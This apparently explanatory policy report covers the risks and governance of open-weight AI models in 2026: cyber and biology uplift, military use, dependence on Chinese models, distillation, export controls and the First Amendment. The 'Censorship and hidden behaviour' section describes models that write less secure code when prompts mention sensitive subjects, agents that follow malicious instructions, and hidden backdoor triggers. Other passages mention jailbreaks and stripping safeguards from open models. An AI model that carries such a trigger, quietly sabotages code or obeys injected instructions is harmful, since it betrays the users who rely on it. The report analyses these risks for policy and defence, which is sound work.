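Public weights also make outside inspection easier. When AISI and CAISI tested K3 before its weights were released, they could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. With the weights, outside researchers can run any test they like, and some safety research is impossible without access to the weights. But published weights can't be recalled, so inspecting them can only help defenders learn what to prepare for.

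Security teams have more flaws than they have time to repair, so they rank them by severity and by whether criminals are already using them. The Japanese institute suggests also considering whether an open model has just become able to exploit the flaw. It hasn't yet tested whether this improves the ranking.

The lag matters because defenders can use the best closed models before attackers have an open equivalent. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights between four and five months after Mythos Preview was announced. It had held them back for two weeks while security partners tested the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

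Finding a flaw is only the beginning. A programmer has to write a correction, and everyone who uses the software has to install it. A flaw stays open to attackers with the new open model for roughly:

time to find, correct and install − capability lag

| Time defenders need | Exposure with a 7-month lag | Exposure with a 4-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | None | None |
| 6 months | None | 2 months |
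| 12 months | 5 months | 8 months |

A browser that updates itself may be fixed within days. Hospital equipment and industrial machinery can take much longer because owners may have to stop using a machine to update it, and some old devices no longer get fixes. A shorter lag therefore hurts these owners most, while people whose devices update automatically may hardly notice.

The calculation assumes that attackers have to wait for the open model. If the closed model is sold to the public, some attackers will get round its safeguards or buy resold access, which shortens the defenders' head start. The calculation also assumes that the defenders who need the time can use the closed model. A restricted release protects the software that the chosen partners examine, but a small utility company outside the programme may get a comparable tool only when somebody publishes one.

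### Biology

The worry about biology is that a model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen they couldn't have made otherwise. Researchers call this help "uplift". Measuring it requires comparing people who have the model with people who have only ordinary sources, such as the internet and textbooks, but most tests measure something easier.

Some evaluations test what models know. AISI reported in December 2025 that AI models outperformed experts with PhDs at answering open-ended questions about biology and chemistry, writing laboratory protocols and working out why an experiment had failed. In the same report, AISI put open models four to eight months behind closed ones in general. If the lag in biology is similar, the best open models have probably reached that level by now. But a successful experiment also requires materials, equipment and practical skill.

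Other evaluations test whether models refuse dangerous requests. In July 2026, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did, and that people running their own copy could get round its safeguards. Neither finding shows that the model's answers would enable anyone to do something new.

OpenAI came closer to measuring marginal risk in 2025, before it published the weights of a model called gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI researchers adapted a copy to be as capable as possible at dangerous biological tasks, to see what a determined attacker might achieve. The copy did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3. It may have been slightly better than the open models then available, but not substantially better. OpenAI used this comparison in deciding to publish the weights. The approach is sound, but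 the result applies only to gpt-oss, and much stronger open models have appeared since.

The most direct evidence on uplift comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks relevant to work with viruses. About 5% of those with AI models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 7% of those with only the internet. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks, but the differences weren't statistically significant. So few people finished in either group that the trial can't rule out a modest benefit, and it didn't test the open models of 2026 or people who already had training.

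These results don't show how much current open models add to biological risk. They give no good evidence that an open model has let a novice make a weapon, or that the next one couldn't help a trained person. The possible harm is large enough that even a small increase in its probability would matter, so the lack of recent trials is more serious here than it would be for most kinds of crime.

Open models also help defenders here, since scientists can adapt them for work on vaccines or diagnosis. But a few months' lag helps much less than in cyber defence, because a new vaccine needs trials, factories and people willing to take it, while a software company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day. Governments can start on defences that work against many pathogens, such as better ventilation or checks on orders for synthetic DNA, before an open model becomes dangerous, because these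 defences don't depend on knowing which model comes next.

### Military use

Armed forces want open weights because they often work on networks without internet access, and they don't want a foreign company to see their questions or cut off the service. A downloaded model meets both needs for any military with the hardware to run it.

Reuters reported in November 2024 that a group including members of the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's main research institute, had adapted an early version of Llama, Meta's open model. They built ChatBIT from it to answer military questions and handle intelligence, which Meta's licence prohibited. The version they used had only 13 billion weights, and Meta dismissed it as outdated.

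Chinese forces have since turned to Chinese models. In October 2025, Reuters found that a dozen procurement notices issued by army bodies that year mentioned DeepSeek and one mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. Such notices show what an army wants to buy, not what works in the field, but they suggest that an American release adds less military risk than it did in 2024, at least with respect to China. An army with access to DeepSeek and Kimi gains little from another American model unless it is clearly better.

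American defence suppliers use open models for the same practical reason. Within days of the report on ChatBIT, Meta said it would let US national security agencies and their contractors use Llama. Wired reported in November 2025 that Lilt, a company that helps the US military analyse foreign-language intelligence, has to install its software on government servers cut off from the internet. Lilt had relied on its own models and on open ones such as Llama, and was trying out gpt-oss.

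Published weights are a file of numbers with no way to check who is running them, so one release can serve opposing sides. A model that can summarise reports for an American analyst can do the same for a Chinese one. Offline use and the freedom to adapt the model make it useful to a friendly army, but they also prevent the developer from refusing an unfriendly one.

Each side could also manage without open weights to some extent. A developer can install a closed model on a government's secure servers under contract, so a rich country with friendly AI companies gains mainly convenience, lower costs and a wider choice of suppliers from open weights. States and armed groups with no AI company to supply them gain more, because a published model may be the only capable one they can run without anyone's permission.

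Open models' lag behind closed ones probably matters less to armies than to people defending computer networks. Armed forces usually take years to test and introduce new equipment, so a rival that gets a similar model six months later may not be six months behind in the field. Military hacking is an exception, because a new exploit can be useful at once. A state with early access to the best closed models has a few months to repair its own systems or break into someone else's before the same ability is free to download.

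## Dependence on another country's open models

A country that downloads an open-weight model can keep using it even if relations with the developer's country break down. But people who build on it usually come to want newer versions, technical help, trained staff and suitable chips, all of which a foreign supplier can restrict or charge for. The debate is mostly about Chinese companies, which make most of the leading open-weight models.

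### What users need after the download

*Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) argues that countries that use another country's open models come to depend on the next release rather than on the weights they have already downloaded. A model file from 2026 will work just as well in 2028, but by then competitors may be using a much better model.

How much power this gives the developer depends on the user's alternatives, which are to keep the old model or switch to a rival's. If a rival offers an equally good model for free, then:

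most the developer can charge for an upgrade = the upgrade's value or the cost of switching, whichever is smaller

Suppose an upgrade is worth $900,000 to a firm, and moving to a rival's model would take five engineers six months at $20,000 a month each. Switching would cost $600,000, so the developer could charge up to that much for the upgrade. If the upgrade were worth only $100,000, the firm would refuse to pay more than that and would keep using its old model. Open weights limit the developer's power because the firm can always keep the old version, whereas the provider of a hosted model can withdraw it.

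Switching to another model tends to get harder as people build on the one they have. A firm that has fine-tuned one model has to repeat the work on the new one, and its engineers have to learn new tools. Training programmes can also steer people towards one supplier's products. Sharma reports that Huawei has promised to train 150,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa and 300,000 in Pakistan, though American companies run similar programmes.

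Cloud services are another source of dependence, since few users can run the largest models themselves. Alibaba gives away its Qwen models partly to attract customers to Alibaba Cloud. Huawei launched an Arabic language model when it opened a group of data centres in Egypt.

Developers can also design models to suit particular chips. A number format is a rule for storing a value in a fixed number of bits, and chips work fastest with formats their circuits support directly. In August 2025, DeepSeek released a model in a little-known format and said it had designed the format for the next generation of Chinese-made chips. If many people use such models, chip makers have a reason to support the format, and users have a reason to buy chips that support it.

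The link between Chinese models and Chinese chips is still weak. Chips from eight Chinese makers could run the major model DeepSeek released in spring 2026 on the day it came out, but Sharma notes that adapting a Chinese model to American chips takes only days.

### Kimi K3's licence

Moonshot lets anyone download Kimi K3 free of charge, but Moonshot AI's licence treats some businesses differently:

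- A company that sells access to the model needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates have more than $20 million in revenue over any 12 months.
- A commercial product must display the name "Kimi K3" if it has more than 100 million monthly users or earns more than $20 million a month.
- Neither condition applies to a firm that uses the model only internally, or to anyone who gets it through Moonshot or one of its certified partners.

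The $20 million limit counts all of a hosting company's revenue, not just what it earns from K3. Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope* calls the limit "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it.

Moonshot has used this clause to seek a share of the income from K3. China Economic Review's *China’s Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026) relays a Reuters report that Moonshot wanted up to 30% of what the three American companies earned from the model. The talks were at an early stage in August. Outlook Business' *China's Moonshot Seeks Revenue-Sharing Deals With US Tech Giants* reports that Moonshot already had a revenue-sharing agreement with the Chinese company Chinasoft International.

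Such a fee would weaken the price competition that makes open models cheap. A host that keeps only 70% of its revenue has to charge more to cover its costs:

lowest price = running cost ÷ (1 − Moonshot's share)

$7 ÷ (1 − 0.30) = $10

A 30% revenue share would raise hosts' lowest sustainable price by 43%. The Tencent Technology (腾讯科技) article *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成* notes that K3's hosts charge surprisingly similar prices given their different costs, but it found no evidence that Moonshot had set a uniform price.

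Terms can also tighten from one release to the next. Willison points out that the July 2025 licence for Kimi K2 added only the requirement to display the name. People can avoid K3's conditions by continuing to use K2, but they give up a year of improvements. Closed American companies can also change their terms, and Meta's licence for its open Llama models has a commercial restriction too.

### The House investigation

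On 20 November 2026, John Moolenaar, chairman of the US House Select Committee on China, and Andrew Garbarino, chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, published *Beijing's AI Playbook*, a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Their inquiry began in April with letters to the rental platform Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They added the delivery company DoorDash in July.

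All three companies provided documents and briefed the committees' staff. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describes what they disclosed:

- Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day.
- Anysphere built its main model, Composer 2, on a base model from Moonshot. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base model.
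- DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Replacing one of them, which was part of a larger system, could take up to six months, but DoorDash could stop using most of the others almost immediately.

DoorDash's answer is the best direct evidence of how dependent a company has become, and it is fairly reassuring. The $5,000 threshold is low, so all 25 families together might have cost as little as $125,000. Airbnb and DoorDash had paid nothing to Chinese developers, so sales figures would not be a measure of how much they used the models.

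The table summarises the five findings under the committees' headings, based on Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

| Finding | Main evidence | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| American businesses widely use Chinese open-weight models, but much of this use is hard to track | Chinese models made up 41% of a year's downloads from the leading website for open models | Downloads don't show how much people use a model |
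| Companies choose them for their price, flexibility and performance, and lack a competitive American alternative | The best American open model ranked tenth, behind six Chinese ones | Newer American models such as Beam could change the ranking |
| Much of China's progress relies on abilities extracted from American models, and American firms sell Chinese developers training data | A warning from three US agencies, and a press report of about $500 million a year in data sales | Nobody outside the Chinese companies can easily measure how much this helped |
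| China deliberately uses open weights to make other countries dependent, and its companies have begun to charge | State funding, official plans for an open-source system with international influence, and new licence terms | The plans may not succeed |
| The risks are growing, and ordinary tests may miss some of them | Insecure code in response to some prompts, and GLM-5.3's hacking ability | People can remove safeguards from any country's open models |

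The chairmen made 12 recommendations, including a national programme to develop American open-weight models, a standard for recording where models come from, and regular government tests of Chinese models. They would keep Chinese models out of federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk parts of critical infrastructure. They also propose sharing information about threats, penalising unauthorised extraction from American models, and working with allies.

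They also propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. This would address the problem that Anysphere's case revealed, since customers can't judge the risks of a base model if they don't know the product uses it. It would also help with American and European models, whose flaws can spread to other products too.

The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) is partly a political document. The chairmen of both committees behind it are Republicans, and the Select Committee announced it under the headline "China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models". Some of the evidence is in a classified annex that outsiders can't check. The committees also consulted American frontier developers, who compete with the Chinese companies.

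The facts about the three companies are more reliable than the broader claims about Chinese strategy, because the companies supplied them and had little reason to exaggerate their use of Chinese models. But the committees chose these companies as illustrations, so the three cases don't show how much American business as a whole depends on Chinese models.

Some of the evidence is also weaker than it seems. The committees found Chinese military tenders that called for DeepSeek and other Chinese models, and noted that large American companies use some of the same model families. An army's use of a public model doesn't make the model more dangerous to others who download it.

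In Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026), Chinese industry experts call the investigation politically motivated and warn that it would raise costs for American businesses. Global Times is Chinese state media and has an obvious interest, but the chairmen themselves had acknowledged Chinese models' competitive abilities, lower costs and greater customisation in their July letter to DoorDash, which appears in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026).

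Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, expects companies to choose the cheaper product whatever the security risk (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). His view suggests that warnings will do little unless American developers offer a comparable product.

### Distillation

In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a capable model and trains its own model to answer in the same way. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, explains that developers can target particular skills by choosing what to ask (CNAS, 2026). Distillation is often legitimate. Many companies use it to make smaller versions of their own models, and OpenAI sells distillation tools to its customers.

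The dispute is over large-scale distillation without the provider's permission. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Just Security. OpenAI made similar accusations against DeepSeek. Google reported a separate attack involving 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare.

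In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI went further in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies describe distillation as the core of these companies' strategy and believe it has cut the time and money the companies need to train frontier models.

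China denies this. Its embassy called an earlier White House accusation "pure slander", according to the headline of PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns*. But large-scale distillation seems likely to have taken place, because several American companies and agencies have made similar accusations, and the companies can see the accounts and requests on their own servers.

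It is much less clear how much it contributed. If the average exchange in Anthropic's case had about 1,000 tokens, the total would be:

16 million × 1,000 = 16 billion tokens

That is only about 0.1% of the 14.8 trillion tokens DeepSeek used to train V3. However, developers mostly use distilled answers after the main phase of training, when a small amount of good material can greatly improve a model's reasoning or programming. To measure the effect, someone would have to train the same model with and without those answers.

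GLM-5.3 is a reason to doubt that distillation explains everything. It nearly matched Claude Mythos Preview at building exploits, but Anthropic had restricted access to that model, so Z.ai probably had little chance to distil it directly. Z.ai could still have learned from other models.

Keeping a model's weights private prevents exact copies, but distillation still limits how well a company can keep an ability to itself, because every useful answer can help train another model. A provider can look for suspicious accounts or restrict each customer's usage, but Anthropic's figures work out at only about 670 exchanges per account. A limit low enough to prevent distillation at that rate would also affect many ordinary customers.

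Restricting a model to a few trusted partners gives much better protection, but also reduces sales and keeps the model from people who could use it well. For models on general sale, keeping the weights closed probably delays the spread of their abilities more than it prevents it.

If the agencies are right, Chinese developers also depend on American models to improve their own. Michael Kratsios, a White House technology adviser, argued in April that the abilities of distilled models may not last as American companies get better at detecting distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Successful detection could therefore slow the next Chinese releases, and countries that had built on Chinese models would have to wait longer for upgrades or switch to other models.

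### Censorship and hidden behaviour

People who download a model also get whatever behaviour its developer trained into it. Chinese developers have to follow their government's rules on political speech, and tests have found clear effects:

- The House China committee reported in April 2025 that 85% of DeepSeek's answers on politically sensitive subjects were censored or contained misinformation, according to Tech Policy Press' *US House Select Committee Report Accuses DeepSeek of Spying*.
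- Independent researchers whom the House report cites found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when the request mentioned politically sensitive subjects.
- A report on Chinese AI from CNAS (2026) cites a finding that agents based on DeepSeek were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions.

The censorship figure is more than a year old and may not apply to current models. Censorship also matters more for some uses than others. It could seriously mislead pupils who use a model to study Chinese history, but it would rarely affect a summary of a complaint about a holiday flat.

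The result about insecure code is more worrying because the user may not notice the problem. It doesn't prove sabotage, since training a model to avoid certain subjects could make its other work worse whenever those subjects come up. Similarly, an agent may follow malicious instructions simply because its developer did too little safety training. A firm can check whether sensitive words affect a model's code by giving it the same programming task with and without them and comparing the security flaws.

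A developer could also train a model to misbehave only when its input contains a particular trigger. Having the weights helps testers look for the trigger, but they can't identify it just by inspecting billions of numbers, and they can't try every possible input. A clean test result therefore makes a hidden trigger less likely but doesn't rule one out.

The House committees accept that running a model in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending user data to China. The remaining danger depends on what the model is allowed to do. A model that only summarises documents on an isolated computer can do little harm beyond producing a bad summary. If a firm lets the same model write software or operate machinery, a hidden flaw could be serious. American and European models can have hidden flaws too, and Sharma recommends inspecting both open and closed models.

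### Does the comparison with Huawei hold?

American politicians often compare Chinese AI models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. In the foreword to their House Homeland Security Committee report, the chairmen recall that a congressional committee warned about this equipment in 2012. Small rural phone companies kept buying it because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later paid to remove it. Sharma writes that the approved costs rose from $1.9 billion to $4.98 billion, and that the work was unfinished after six years.

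The comparison with network equipment works badly for model weights. A government can order a company to remove physical equipment, but nobody can be sure of finding every copy of a file. The developer also can't remotely switch off a model that has been downloaded. Models are usually easier to replace, too. A phone company had to buy new radios and send people out to install them, whereas DoorDash could stop using most of its Chinese models almost at once.

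The chairmen argue that AI is harder to deal with because people can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products. This does make models harder to trace, as Composer 2 shows. But tracing models is a different problem from the cost of replacing them, and the $5 billion bill for Huawei's equipment is a poor guide to that cost.

Sharma thinks the comparison with Huawei fits what surrounds the weights, such as cloud services and chips, much better than the weights themselves. Chinese state banks lent Huawei's customers money on easy terms to buy expensive equipment. With AI, the weights are free and customers pay later for cloud services and chips. In both cases, the supplier gains power from a long relationship with its customers. Americans feared that China would use Huawei's equipment to spy or to shut down networks, but Sharma notes that there is no publicly confirmed case of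 a Huawei backdoor being used for state espionage.

Ethiopia's phone network shows how dependence on a foreign supplier can develop. In 2006, ZTE offered the country $1.5 billion in Chinese state credit to build a national network, without requiring the economic reforms that Western lenders wanted. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years. But Ethiopia had awarded huge contracts without competition, which left it with little bargaining power. It recovered some by dividing the next contract between ZTE and Huawei.

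Buyers of AI models have more choice than Ethiopia had. They can switch between models from Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba, or to an American or French model. Competition between Chinese companies protects buyers if one company raises its prices, but not if the Chinese government restricts exports by all of the companies, as it has reportedly considered.

Sharma considers the dependence shallow for now, because a ministry that can retrain its system on an American model within months is still free to switch. That could change if fine-tuned models, tools and trained engineers accumulate around Chinese models faster than users can switch. It would be a warning sign if Southeast Asian countries, which now build on both American and Chinese models, stopped doing so.

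### Countries that adopt open models for independence

Many governments see open models as a way to depend less on both the United States and China, a goal they call "AI sovereignty". *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo by Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance from a June 2026 workshop, explains that few of these governments expect to make everything themselves. Most want a choice of suppliers and a fallback if they lose access to foreign AI.

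When the US government blocked access to Anthropic's Fable model, people in other countries worried mainly that Washington could switch off a service they relied on, and less about the model's possible dangers, according to the memo. Downloading a model protects users against this kind of cut-off, whichever country the model came from.

CNAS's Sovereign AI Index covers 139 government-backed projects outside the United States and China. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, by a co-author of the index, analyses its 50 language-model projects using figures from January 2026. Of the 40 that disclose how they built their models, 19 started from existing open weights, 17 trained from scratch and 4 did both. So 23 of the 40, or 58%, rely at least partly on somebody else's model.

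Some projects used more than one base model, which makes 36 known uses in total. Five groups of models account for 35 of them.

| Base model | Developer | Uses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | Meta (United States) | 14 |
| Mistral and Mixtral | Mistral (France) | 7 |
| Gemma | Google (United States) | 6 |
| Qwen | Alibaba (China) | 5 |
| Whisper | OpenAI (United States) | 3 |

These projects therefore depended far more on American models than on Chinese ones. Only one project had used China's Qwen before 2025, but one more adopted it in each quarter of that year (two in Thailand, one in Uganda and one in the United Arab Emirates). At that pace, Chinese models could be the base for about a quarter of new projects by the end of 2027. Their share of global AI workloads grew much faster, from 1% in late 2024 to 30% a year later, according to War on the Rocks' *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How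 to Stop the Security Risks* (2026).

The supply of new open weights is uncertain in both the United States and China. Meta decided that its Muse Spark model was unsuitable for open release, and Alibaba has signalled that it may become more closed. Projects built on Llama or Qwen can keep using their current models but may have to look elsewhere for newer ones. In 2025, new European projects, including Apertus in Switzerland and ALIA in Spain, increasingly trained their models from scratch.

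Malaysia's case shows that independence also depends on hardware. In 2025, the government launched what it called sovereign AI, a DeepSeek model running on Huawei chips, but retracted the announcement within a day under pressure from the United States. Nobody could have taken the model's weights away, but Malaysia still had to consider how the US government would react to the chips. The new US rule on remote access, which requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, gives the US further influence over such choices.

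How much independence an open model gives a country also depends on the task. An older model may be good enough to translate official forms or answer questions about benefits, and a government can keep using it for years. Defending a national power grid may require the best model available, which is usually a closed American one. Many countries also lack the money and expertise to carry out their AI plans.

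The workshop memo discusses whether several medium-sized countries could pool their purchasing power to build an alternative. They would have to agree on technical standards and who pays, and the United States might try to win them over one at a time. Decentralised training could in principle let the countries combine their computers, but it is still far from producing frontier models. For now, they would need ordinary data centres and a reliable supply of chips.

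## What governments can lawfully restrict

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign person could use two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had no quick way to tell which users were foreign, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. It could do this because it had never published the weights. Governments have other legal tools, from sanctions to safety reviews, but most become much less effective once a developer publishes a model's weights.

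### The order against Anthropic

Export controls usually apply to goods and technologies that the Commerce Department has listed publicly in advance. Here the department used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company immediately and without public consultation. It had earlier used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

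The letter gave two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

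The order also applied inside the United States, under the "deemed exports" rule. If a company in California gives controlled technology to an Indian engineer in its office, the law treats this as an export to India. Commerce's letter therefore covered foreign customers living in America and Anthropic's foreign employees, though not permanent residents.

Anthropic and the government disagreed about the danger. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way round Fable's safeguards that essentially involved asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company found that this exposed only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the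 jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model.

On 26 June, Commerce let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the sudden loss of the models had weakened allied countries' cyber capabilities. Commerce ended the whole order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned with a new safety filter that Commerce's AI lab had tested, according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*.

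### Whether using a hosted model is an export

A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code. Fable users send prompts and get answers, but never see the weights or the code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* therefore considers it a stretch to call this a release. It also points out that the regulation on military intelligence names specific countries, whereas the order covered foreigners from every country.

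Commerce's earlier positions also weaken its case. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export, and Mayer Brown notes that companies have widely relied on them. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought Commerce lacked this power. The November rule on remote access to computing power avoids part of the problem by attaching the licence requirement to the chips.

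Commerce could reply that access to a model is equivalent to a release, because a user with enough prompts can copy much of what the model does, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review compares this with compiled software, the form of a program that a computer runs. The deemed-export rule excludes compiled software, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from it. The possibility of laborious copying has therefore not been enough to make something a release.

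Rozenshtein also suggests that some of a model's answers may themselves be controlled technology. If Fable wrote information needed to develop attack software already covered by the export rules, sending that information to a foreigner might be an export. This seems a better argument for restricting particular answers than for restricting two entire models, which is what the letter did.

Four members of the House, two from each party, asked Commerce what evidence and standards it had used (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, from the Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). On 23 June, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Commerce ended the order a week later, so the court had little time to decide whether remote use counts as an export.

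### Why the same order would fail against downloaded weights

Model weights fit export law much better than hosted access does. Rozenshtein calls them the cleanest fit because they are the technology itself, and giving them to a foreign national probably counts as a release. A government could use an export order to stop a developer from sending private weights to a foreign partner.

But suppose Anthropic had published Fable's weights on 1 June and received the letter on 12 June. It could have stopped its own service and removed its download page. By then, other companies would have been hosting the model and people in many countries would have had copies. An "is informed" letter applies to the company that receives it. Commerce would therefore have had to write to each American host or issue a general rule, neither of which would have removed the copies abroad.

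Commerce's own regulations would also have been an obstacle, because section 734.7 exempts technology and software that are already public. For example, a foreign student in California who downloads public weights isn't receiving a deemed export.

American export controls are hard to apply to Kimi K3 because they mainly govern what leaves the United States and what happens to American technology abroad, and K3 is a Chinese model that Americans bring into the country. The Commerce Department could try to stop an American host from serving K3 to foreign customers, but they could get the same weights elsewhere.

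The four House members asked whether unrestricted open-weight models had the same abilities as Fable and Mythos. If they did, the order would have denied foreigners a monitored model when they could download an unmonitored one with the same abilities. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) concludes that export controls can still help, but only if they target the right chokepoints. Chips are the clearest example of such a chokepoint.

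### The short-lived control on closed weights

The United States once wrote a general licence requirement for model weights. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department published the AI Diffusion Rule, which created a category, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. *The Open Weight Paradox* points out that the rule excluded models with published weights.

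Oddly, the exclusion meant that the rule controlled private transfers but let developers decide whether to publish. Suppose two American companies had equally capable models above the threshold. The first would have needed a licence to install its model on a customer's servers in a country the rule restricted. The second could have published its weights for everyone, including that customer, without a licence.

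A decentralised network that kept its weights private could have had more trouble, because every participant in a DiLoCo run holds a full copy of the model. If the run had crossed the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, an American participant might have needed a licence each time they sent updated weights to a foreign one. Publishing the weights after every round would probably have avoided this. No network has come close to the threshold, so the question never arose.

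The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule. Harvard Law Review treats this as a repeal, while Mayer Brown describes a policy of not enforcing the rule. Either way, companies don't currently need a licence under 4E091. A year after the announcement, Commerce had no ready-made category for Anthropic's models. Mayer Brown suggests Commerce could create one with 0Y521, a holding category for new technologies. Developers would then know in advance which abilities require a licence.

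### Published information and free speech

Section 734.7 is a regulation, so Commerce could narrow it without Congress. A ban on publishing weights would then be open to challenge under the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects freedom of speech. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which stop people from publishing something instead of punishing them afterwards.

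The closest precedent concerns encryption. In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to share an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper about it. The State Department refused permission for both under its export rules. Bernstein sued, and a district court held that the source code, like the paper, was speech, as Lawfare recounts.

A panel of appeal judges agreed in 1999, partly because cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to one another. The full appeals court then withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its encryption rules before the court decided. *Bernstein* is therefore influential, but it did not set a binding rule that all code is free to publish.

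In 2001, another appeals court accepted that code can be speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocks DVDs. The judges reasoned that the law targeted what the program did, not any ideas it expressed. A government could similarly argue that a restriction on weights targets a model's ability to write exploits.

Weights are also less like ordinary speech than source code is. Programmers write source code in a language that other programmers can read, whereas an automatic process sets the weights, which are billions of numbers that nobody can read as an argument. But researchers publish weights so that others can study them, and people use the model to write text that is clearly speech.

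Legal scholars haven't agreed on how these points balance:

- Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. They still classify a restriction on open release as a prior restraint.
- Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, examine whether weights are protected expression, which depends heavily on the line between what a thing expresses and what it does.
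- Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the status of weights unclear and recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections anyway.

A government that ignored Vagle's advice could lose its whole system in court. The Supreme Court set out the usual protections in a 1965 case about film censorship. The censor must decide within a short fixed time, the applicant must get a prompt court ruling, and the government must prove its case. The letter to Anthropic included none of these protections. A law that required review of a few highly capable models and met all three conditions would have a much better chance in court than an open-ended power to forbid publication.

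Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, probably can't claim First Amendment rights for what it publishes in China, but its American users might have a right to receive it. In 1965, the Supreme Court struck down a law that required Americans to ask the post office before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad, because the law interfered with their right to receive it. If model weights are speech, Americans could make a similar argument about downloading Kimi K3.

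### Sanctions on developers

The US Commerce Department put Zhipu AI, the developer of GLM-5.3, on its Entity List in January 2025. The listing restricts what other companies can export to Zhipu, but not what Zhipu can publish, and Americans could still download GLM-5.3 in 2026.

Treasury sanctions would go further by forbidding Americans to deal with a listed company. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that sanctions over Chinese models are "on the table", according to Lawfare. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations answered with a letter warning against broad restrictions on open models. The Treasury has not sanctioned Chinese developers for publishing models.

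Sanctions would restrict some uses of Kimi K3 more than others. The model's licence requires large hosts to have an agreement with Moonshot. If sanctions forbade those agreements, large American hosts would have to stop offering the model or breach the licence. A firm that runs a downloaded copy internally needs no agreement, so officials would have much less to block.

Congress has also barred the president from using the law behind most Treasury sanctions to control "informational materials", as Harvard Law Review explains. Courts would have to decide whether model weights qualify. This protection is stronger than section 734.7, because Commerce can amend its own regulation but only Congress can change the statute.

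Sanctions are poorly suited to a project without an owner. In 2022, the Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a set of blockchain programs that hid the source of cryptocurrency payments. Some of the programs ran automatically, and nobody could change or remove them. In 2024, an appeals court ruled that these programs weren't property that the Treasury could block, since nobody owned or controlled them. The Treasury lifted the sanctions the next year. The same argument could apply to a decentralised network that trained and ran a model with no one in charge, though the organisers of present networks would be easier to name.

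### Liability for hosts

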